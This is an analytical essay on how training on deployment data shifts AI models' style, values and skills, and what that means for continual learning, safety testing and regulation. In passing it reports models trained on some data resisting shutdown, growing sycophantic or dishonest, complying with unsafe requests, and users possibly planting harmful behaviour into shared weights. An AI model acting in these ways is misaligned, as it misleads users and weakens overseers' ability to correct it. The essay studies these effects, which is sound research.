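Some direct evidence shows that training on real conversations changes a model's behaviour in unrelated tests. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that further training on the ChatGPT conversations in WildChat shifted how models answered MMLU questions with hints added, even though the method included a term meant to hold behaviour steady. Training on empathetic replies also shifted their answers. These tests measured reactions to hints, so they show that behaviour drifted, but not that the models took on a new persona.

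Predicting such shifts in advance is harder. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used training examples designed to make a model prefer a particular target, such as pandas. People and language models had screened out any visible connection to the target. Neither a keyword search nor a reading by GPT-4o predicted any effect. The researchers' own method averages a model's internal activity over the training examples, then adds that average to the model's activity while it answers test questions. This imitates the effect of training without changing any weights. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target when asked for its favourite animal, place or leader.

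| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted the right direction for three targets, but badly underestimated the effect for Reagan and predicted the wrong direction for New York City. Wang and colleagues also reported the best result from a range of settings, so a developer who did not know the answer might do worse. Every training example was slanted, whereas a real dataset would mix slanted examples with ordinary ones.

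Predictions from preference data have been more accurate. Bhalla and colleagues compared the features of preferred and rejected answers in the Dolci dataset before training on it. Their predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much each group of features changed (R² = 0.9). They explained 58% for changes tied to one kind of prompt, partly because some kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1% of the data. The researchers correctly predicted that the model would comply with more unsafe requests, and they found examples that taught flattery in answers to physics questions.

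People find such effects hard to predict. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for small datasets, of about 150 examples each, that change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. The search found 6,575 of them. One consists of everyday questions and answers, yet a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised. In a test with 64 of the datasets, machine-learning researchers correctly named a behaviour that the data caused in 63% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. A frontier model scored 86%, but much of its lead came from often predicting that the data would make a model resist shutdown, which is a common side effect.

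Of these datasets, 72% also worked on all five of the other models that Ye and colleagues tried. The share was 85% for datasets that made a model talk as if it lived in the nineteenth century and 55% for those that changed its answers about drunk driving. That fits the idea that persona passes easily between models, but it is only one comparison. The researchers had searched for datasets with side effects, so the large number does not show how often ordinary data has them. Some datasets also failed to produce their effect when the team trained on them again.

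The training method may also matter. In *subliminal learning*, a model told to love cats writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists sometimes starts to favour cats. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes this to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on set of weights. Ye and colleagues used LoRA, as did Wang and colleagues in their tests of preferences, so their results may overstate what happens when a developer trains all of a model's weights. This doubt does not apply to the habits that Murray and colleagues found, because those appeared in models that companies had already released.

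### Verbal habits and values

Goblin metaphors are almost no evidence of a model's values. A model can repeat a stock phrase while correcting a user's mistake, or flatter someone without using one. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, therefore argue that counting phrases cannot measure sycophancy. Testers have to compare what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted. OpenAI's account of the goblins includes no such test, so it shows that the model's style drifted but not whether anything else changed.

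Some changes in style also change a model's values. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to sound warmer. The warmer models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and they affirmed false beliefs more often, especially when the user expressed sadness. Their scores on standard benchmarks did not fall.

Data meant to teach a skill can shift values too. Ye and colleagues cite a business-skills dataset that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, a problem found after deployment. Anthropic left that part of the training out of the next version, Opus 4.8. Its *System Card* (2026) reports markedly better honesty when the model works as an agent, but somewhat weaker resistance to prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack an agent. The omitted training had also covered dealing with hostile agents,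 so Anthropic may have given up some skill to remove the dishonesty.

A new verbal habit is a good reason to test a model's values, but it doesn't measure them well. It is better evidence about the training, because it suggests that some reward or dataset is producing behavior that nobody specified.

### Finding and removing a habit

Developers have a large advantage over outsiders here because they can inspect the rewards and the data. Outside researchers suspect that preference training also explains why chatbots overuse words such as "delve". *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) extends the idea to a whole figure of speech but concedes that the link is an inference. Outsiders may not even know which version they are testing. Wu and colleagues note that Xiaomi replaced MiMo-V2.6-Pro with a less repetitive version under the same name three days after release.

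A search for known words finds only habits that somebody has already noticed. Murray and colleagues built a tool that starts from a description of a fault, such as contradicting users without reason. It generates hundreds of varied prompts, scores the answers, and focuses on the prompt features that produced the worst answers. At the end of the search, 52% of the answers collected from Haiku 4.5 were unwarranted contradictions, compared with 9% for Opus 4.5. These rates come from a deliberate search for failures, so they don't measure how often the fault occurs in ordinary use.

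After OpenAI found the cause of the goblins, it removed the reward and filtered training data that contained creature words. This came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. According to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, the instruction appeared twice and banned mention of all animals and creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Such an instruction suppresses the habit but leaves it in the weights, and any Codex user can remove the instruction.

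Filtering by word suits a habit that consists of particular words. For broader traits such as cheerfulness or overconfidence, Bhalla and colleagues had more success with other methods. One is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

new reward = old reward − λ × trait score

The trait score measures how strongly an answer shows the unwanted trait, and the developer chooses λ. If β is 0.5 in the reweighting formula, an accidental bonus of half a point multiplies the odds of a goblin answer by about 2.7, and a penalty of half a point cancels the bonus. In practice, traits overlap, and a penalty on bold text often reduced tables and emojis too, because the detector partly responded to formatting in general.

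Another method, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait, then omits that instruction when people use the model. The model can learn to show the trait only when told to. The Nerdy prompt worked much like an accidental inoculation because it asked for playful language throughout the training that rewarded such language. Mentions of goblins spread anyway, perhaps because the prompt asked for playfulness but never mentioned creatures.

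Sycophancy was much harder to remove than planted references to goblins. It was already high after supervised fine-tuning, and the preference data contained few clear examples for a penalty to act on. As Bhalla and colleagues increased the penalty, sycophancy fell to about its level before preference training but no further, while the model's accuracy began to decline.

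## Whether retraining on deployment answers the continual-learning objection

Retraining can pass on both skills and habits, but only skills that last would answer the continual-learning objection. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, gave the objection its best-known form in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), and he has developed it in several essays since. It runs as follows:

1. To do a whole job as well as a person, a worker needs skills and background knowledge that come from doing that particular job.
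2. A released model loses what it has learned when a session ends, and written notes can't replace practice.
3. To make the learning last, a developer has to change the model's weights, which takes far more data than one workplace produces.
4. Current models therefore can't do whole jobs as well as people, however well they do separate tasks.

Patel's best illustration of local skill comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher, recounted in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). The biologist's work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher called this a textbook problem and said that developers could easily train a model for it. Patel answers that they would have to train it for the way this lab prepares its slides, then again for the next lab, and again for every other small judgement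 in the working day. Employers value people because they pick up such things without a training programme for each.

Patel illustrates the limits of notes with an imaginary music school where each student gets one attempt at the saxophone. When she makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next student, who has never played either. However good the instructions become, no student will play Charlie Parker on the first try. Patel saw a similar problem with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which summarizes long sessions to save space. After summarizing, it would often undo an improvement to the code because the summary had left out the reason for the change.

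The point about data depends on how much more a model stores about text it reads in a session than about text it trains on. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel calculates the difference for Llama 3 70B. The model stores about 320 kilobytes for every token in its current session. Its weights hold only about 0.075 bits per token of training text (70 billion weights of 16 bits, divided by 15 trillion tokens), roughly 35 million times less. A model can therefore use a detail from the current session immediately, but a session of a million tokens would take up 320 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the weights. Newer designs compress this memory. Training stores information compactly but needs many examples. Patel notes that Cursor's Tab model can learn from live use because all its users supply the same kind of data.

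Patel expects the limit to be temporary. In 2025 he guessed that if AI progress stopped immediately, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, and he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. He also expected copies of such an AI to combine what they learned, so one AI would in effect learn every job at once. Supporters of the population-level reply think developers can already get much of that benefit, before any single copy can learn on the job.

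### A million copies and one successor

People didn't accumulate science within one lifetime either. Each generation taught the next what it had learned, so the next started from a better position. If a million copies of a model each work for a week, they have about 19,000 years of experience between them. A month later, the developer could train a new model on what they found out. The copies wouldn't need to remember anything afterwards, because the lessons would reach the successor through its training data. On this reply, one workplace still produces too little data to train on, but the developer can pool data from very many.

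A sceptic can answer that the copies' mistakes go into the pool too. When a model reaches a wrong conclusion, training makes it more confident in that conclusion, and it then makes further mistakes based on it. Over many rounds, the model would become less capable. Training only on finished work, not on the reasoning behind it, might help for a while, but finished work also contains errors. On this view, such a loop could never create knowledge the way mathematicians did for centuries without proof-checking software.

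The reply is that work checked against the world differs from raw output. An agent with a real job runs experiments, asks people and finds out when its program crashes. Science also filters its raw output before teaching it. Researchers turn their notebooks into papers, reviewers reject some of the papers, and teachers condense the rest into textbooks. Before proof software existed, mathematicians checked one another's proofs by reading them.

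Whether wrong lessons die out depends on how many new ones each causes and how many the checks catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training pool contains 100 wrong lessons and each leads to 1.5 new ones in the next round. Without checks, the number grows to about 760 in five rounds. If checks catch half of the new ones each round, only about 24 remain. The checks must catch more than a third for the number to fall.

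But suppose no check can detect 10 of the original 100 errors. After five rounds, the 90 detectable errors have fallen to 21, while the 10 undetectable ones have grown to 76. The developer would see errors fall by about three quarters, when the total had only fallen from 100 to 97.

Experiments on repeated retraining support each side under different conditions. In Kongsilp's simulated shop, skill lasted when lessons were selected by their true outcomes but not when models judged themselves. The grateful customers who approved work with hidden failures made the kind of error that pooling spreads. So retraining on deployment answers the objection for jobs in which somebody can tell good work from bad.

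### Better notes, longer sessions and new methods

*Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, disputes the claim about notes. He argues that a model can read hundreds of thousands of tokens of instructions at once and look up millions more, and that its user can restart it from the same state as often as necessary. It could also write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone. A programmer can record the reason for a code improvement in a comment beside the code, so that the reason is kept even if a summary omits it. Mowshowitz adds that employers invest far more in people. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and about four years of residency, and most companies have put no comparable effort into preparing a model for one role.

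The robot would play the music, which is all an audience pays for. But a person or a model has to be able to state what good playing requires, and the biologist may not be able to explain what makes a dot look like a macrophage. Notes also gave mixed results in the DEAL experiment by Tan and colleagues, depending partly on how well a model used them.

Some researchers hope instead for sessions long enough to hold an employee's first six months of work. Patel doubts that current training would make models good at using such long sessions. He cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models may do worse when a session is longer than those they trained on. Patel suspects that if skill doesn't carry over even from short sessions to long ones, practice on office tasks won't teach a model to build a business.

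Others expect models that learn on the job within a few years. In a comment on Patel's first essay, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that people at work mostly notice whether something went well or badly and adjust, and that reinforcement learning could do much the same. Models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example, but he considers these differences of degree and says both are shrinking. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gave even odds of flexible learning by the end of 2028, because he expects AI to speed up the research that would produce it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, thought the limit might hold only until somebody finds a trick, as happened with training models to reason step by step.

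Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, from early 2026, reports similar optimism at Anthropic. Amodei had said that the problem might be easier than it seems, and researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution during 2026. The best-known new design, Google's Nested Learning, changes some layers quickly and others slowly so that new information does less damage to old. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought it probably just made a model forget a little less. A person still had to prepare the data, and the published tests did not check whether the model could acquire new skills in real settings. Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, written after June 2026, still treats continual learning as something to come.

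Patel has moved somewhat closer to the optimists. In 2025 he saw no obvious way to add lasting learning to a language model. By 2026 he thought the design of the models was probably not the obstacle, and he proposed two ways to train on a single session. In self-distillation, the model learns to answer as it would if it could see the whole session. In what he calls "dreaming", the model builds simulations of its workplace and practises in them. He points to EfficientZero, a game-playing program that plays dozens of imagined steps for each step in the real game. It would probably beat a human novice after each had spent two hours on an unfamiliar Atari game.

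Results so far favour practice, which produced most of the gain in DEAL, whereas self-distillation did poorly on unseen programming problems. But practice requires a task the agent can repeat. Patel thinks agents have been slow to improve at using websites partly because a thousand of them can't practise the same checkout on Amazon, even though it's easy to check whether the order went through. Nobody can rerun a court case or an election either. For such work, a developer would need a good simulation or a model that learns from very few attempts.

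### Getting skill into the weights and adding to it

Retraining has raised skill in several controlled experiments, so the population-level reply is correct that what some copies learn can end up in a successor's weights. But it is doubtful that the experience that matters most reaches the training data. Patel's objection concerns professional work, which developers' business terms mostly keep out of training. Even a hundred million personal chats about topics like recipes and homework would do little to improve a model's skill at the biologist's work.

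Gains have also added up over several rounds when a reliable checker selected the lessons. Patel expects each round to help a model do work closely related to what it already does. In this scheme, a user approves or rejects the result after a week with the model. If the user approves, the developer trains what the model learned that week into the shared weights, and the next version can attempt something slightly further from its original training. The planners trained by Corrêa and colleagues extended their abilities in this way, but their gains soon slowed, and a similar model could not plan in unfamiliar domains. Repeated small extensions may therefore enable a model to do all the work of one profession without enabling it to do the work of another. Weekly verdicts would also share the weaknesses of other ratings, though users would have had more time to find mistakes.

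### Shared skill and local knowledge

Pooling sessions from many workplaces helps most when they need the same thing, and a larger pool may not help at all where their needs differ. Suppose that 70% of companies approve invoices by email and 30% do so in their accounting software. A successor that can't tell which method a company uses does best by always assuming email, and it will be wrong at the other 30% however many sessions it trained on. If something in the session reveals the company's practice, the successor can learn both procedures and when to use each.

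| What the job requires | Example | Can training on pooled sessions teach it? |
|---|---|---|
| A general method | Finding the cause of a software fault | Yes, if somebody can check the result |
| One of several common practices | Approving invoices by email or in software | Yes, if the session shows which one applies |
| A local fact | Which manager signs off large orders | Rarely, but a note can record it |
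| A local skill | Recognizing macrophages on one lab's slides | Only in part; the rest takes local practice |

The last row is what remains of Patel's objection. A general successor could still need less practice at each new site. After training on slides from a thousand laboratories, it might need ten labelled examples from the next one instead of a thousand. Similarly, a successor trained on data from many companies could learn to ask early who approves what. Patel's claim that knowledge of one workplace won't fit into a shared training run can be true even as the amount a model has to learn at each workplace keeps falling.

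A developer could also train a separate version for each customer. Greenblatt thought simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably handle the podcast-editing tasks that had frustrated Patel, but that nobody had yet made this easy to use. One reason is cost, because a set of weights runs efficiently only when many sessions share it. Patel estimates a model like DeepSeek V3 should be generating more than 2,400 sequences at once. A large company with many employees and agents could keep its own version that busy, but an individual might need over a hundred times as much computing power for the same work. Small add-on weights are much cheaper, and according to Transformer each uses about as much memory as a short phone video. They suit modest adjustments better than large new skills.

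Beren Millidge, an AI researcher whom Patel quotes, imagines specialized agents that do different jobs and bring what they learn back to a central model. Patel concedes that merging many customized versions may be harder than training one. Merging also raises the conflict over invoices again, because two versions may have learned opposite rules, each correct for its own employer. And a company that pays for its own version may not want a competitor to benefit from what that version learned.

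Pooled retraining as it works now therefore gives every employer a better-prepared model from time to time, but not one with six months' experience of that particular workplace. That may be good enough for a call centre whose procedures resemble everyone else's, but the lack of local experience matters more in the biologist's lab.

### How long lessons take to return

An employee can apply a lesson the next day. Cursor can update Composer within hours, but a new generation of a frontier model takes much longer. Patel writes that Anthropic's staff began using Mythos in February 2026 and the public got it in June. During those four months, Anthropic could learn nothing from outside users about how Mythos performed.

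A lesson about debugging may stay useful for years, so a delay of several months matters little. But if a company revises a procedure every three months and lessons take four months to reach the successor, the successor will always be working from an old version. Notes are better for such knowledge because anyone can correct them in a minute.

Slower retraining gives hidden faults in a model's work time to appear before anyone trains on it. Faster updates make deployment more like learning on the job, but they increase the risk of the compounding mistakes that sceptics predict.

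### How much current progress comes from deployment

Developers may be making little use of pooled experience, even if it could teach models a great deal. Patel argued in 2026 that labs throw away their most valuable data. He estimated that labs use 30 to 50% of their computing power to run models, and said this does almost nothing to improve them. He compares a model to a brilliant graduate student who gets ever more classroom exercises but never an internship.

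Developers already train on some deployment data, so saying they "throw away" this data is too strong. The phrase is fairer for data from business customers' long professional jobs.

Competition among AI companies suggests that user data hasn't been decisive. In December 2025 Patel observed that the three leading companies kept changing places, and that earlier predictions of a runaway advantage from chat users or synthetic data had not come true. If user feedback were the main source of skill, the company with the most users should have pulled ahead. This evidence is indirect, because rivals hire one another's staff and copy one another's methods, which could hide a real advantage. Patel now predicts that the advantage of being ahead will grow once models learn mainly from deployment, so he evidently doesn't think models learn that way yet.

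Anthropic's history supports the same conclusion. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that before Anthropic changed its terms in 2025, it trained on consumers' chats only if they had opted in. Under the new terms, it may use them unless the user opts out. Anthropic was already among the leading developers before it could have trained on much of this new data. A developer evidently didn't need a large supply of consumer chats to build a frontier model, though Anthropic could still learn from paid raters, volunteers and its own staff.

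Strong models also exist well before the public can rate them. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz discusses an unreleased model that Anthropic called Model 2. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Model 2 had received no public feedback before the test, though feedback on its predecessors could have contributed to its score.

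Anthropic's own staff may be more important here than its ordinary users. *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day, though it warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Staff sessions are long and professional, their results can often be checked, and the staff can recognize a good result. Anthropic may train on these sessions, so population-level learning could be happening on a small scale inside the company, from thousands of expert sessions rather than millions of ordinary ones.

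The closest outside look at the causes of recent progress is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Its team spent 11 weeks on internal performance data, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks. The estimate was 1.4 times when the team included models from other companies. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI that helps with research.

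A model can also contribute to its successor by helping with research, which is separate from deployment feedback. A model that writes code for an experiment speeds up the people who design its successor, even if nobody trains on the session. But the two routes can overlap, because the model may have become useful to researchers partly by training on earlier coding sessions.

METR's estimate also covers only the acceleration. Suppose progress used to run at 1 unit a year and now runs at 2. If AI assistance accounts for 80% of the extra unit, all other causes account for 0.2 units. Even if user data supplied all of that, it would have added only a tenth of current progress. The estimate doesn't limit how much deployment feedback could have contributed to the original unit.

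Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. In the model he uses, progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Doubling labour alone raises progress by 46%, and doubling both doubles it. A company whose researchers have become faster has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, so some of the gain comes from compute. The dispute over AI's share could matter a good deal for policy, but it has little bearing on the role of users, because Tadepalli lowers AI's share by crediting compute.

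Anthropic's new terms took effect in the autumn of 2025, and METR measured faster progress from October 2025 onwards. This timing is weak evidence that the new user data caused the speedup. METR thinks causes other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025, and the data could have been one of them, but Anthropic had only just begun to collect it and needed time to train on it.

Feedback from deployment is probably a minor source of frontier skill at present, and a more important one in products such as coding tools. That judgement could easily be wrong, because the best evidence is secret. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying that the material might help other developers move faster. Outsiders don't know how many staff sessions enter training, what weight user feedback gets, or how a model would have scored without either. When Anthropic announced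 its new terms, it gave no comparison showing how much users' data would improve its models.

### What follows for risk

If deployment mostly changes style and values, tests of dangerous skills would stay valid for longer, but successive versions could become more flattering or more willing to mislead, and scores in mathematics and coding wouldn't reveal it. If deployment mostly adds skill, a model that was safe to release in January because it couldn't do something harmful might be able to do it by June. If it does both, an update could make a model more capable while weakening the restraint that testers had relied on. A developer therefore has to repeat tests of both skill and values, because a good result on one is weak evidence about the other.

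Many proposals for regulating AI assume that a company trains a model, checks it and then releases it. Patel points out that this order makes little sense if the shared model changes every day after learning from millions of sessions. He would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections, and concludes that governments shouldn't settle on a safety regime now. Transformer reports a related point from the computer scientist Yejin Choi, that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid if models go on learning after release.

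Inspections alone would leave long gaps. With daily updates, a quarterly inspection examines about one version in 90, and a dangerous change that arrives at a random time goes unexamined for about 45 days on average. Monthly inspections would cut that to about 15 days. Cursor already runs automated tests before each new version of Composer, so rapid updates leave time for quick checks before release, but not for slow ones such as weeks of work by expert testers. A developer could run quick tests on every version and reserve the slow ones for regular intervals and for any version that differs too much from the last one experts examined.

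If a company accepts any update that lowers a model's honesty score by no more than 0.2 points from the previous version, a hundred updates can lower it by 20 points. Comparing each version with a fixed reference as well would show the decline.

Patel's point is therefore a good argument for continuing checks but a much weaker one for delaying regulation. Regulators can require tests at every substantial change without prescribing how companies train their models. His warning that most research on controlling AI assumes fixed weights is stronger. He knows of little work on keeping a constantly changing model from turning deceptive, or on stopping users from planting harmful behaviour in a model that everyone shares. If a user talks a model into breaking a rule, the effect is limited to that conversation unless the developer trains on it, in which case the behaviour may spread to other users.

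Competition could make these problems worse. If experience after release becomes the main source of skill, a company that tests its best model for four more months before release gives up four months of learning, and Patel expects labs to feel pressure to release sooner. He also predicts that labs will offer discounts to customers who let them train on difficult work, or refuse their best models to those who won't. Customers would find it harder to switch suppliers because they would lose a model with months of experience of their business. If a thousand large companies each had their own version, safety testers would have to examine a thousand models.

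Checks that apply only at public release would not cover learning from staff, because a company could use a model internally for months and train its successor on those sessions before any such check took place. A rule about the speed of progress might not cover it either. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy that applies when progress runs at twice its earlier sustained rate and the cause is plausibly AI that automates research, rather than more compute or other inputs. She judges from METR's report that the company has already crossed it. But if a future doubling came from training on deployment data, Anthropic could arguably class that data as another input, and the threshold might not apply.
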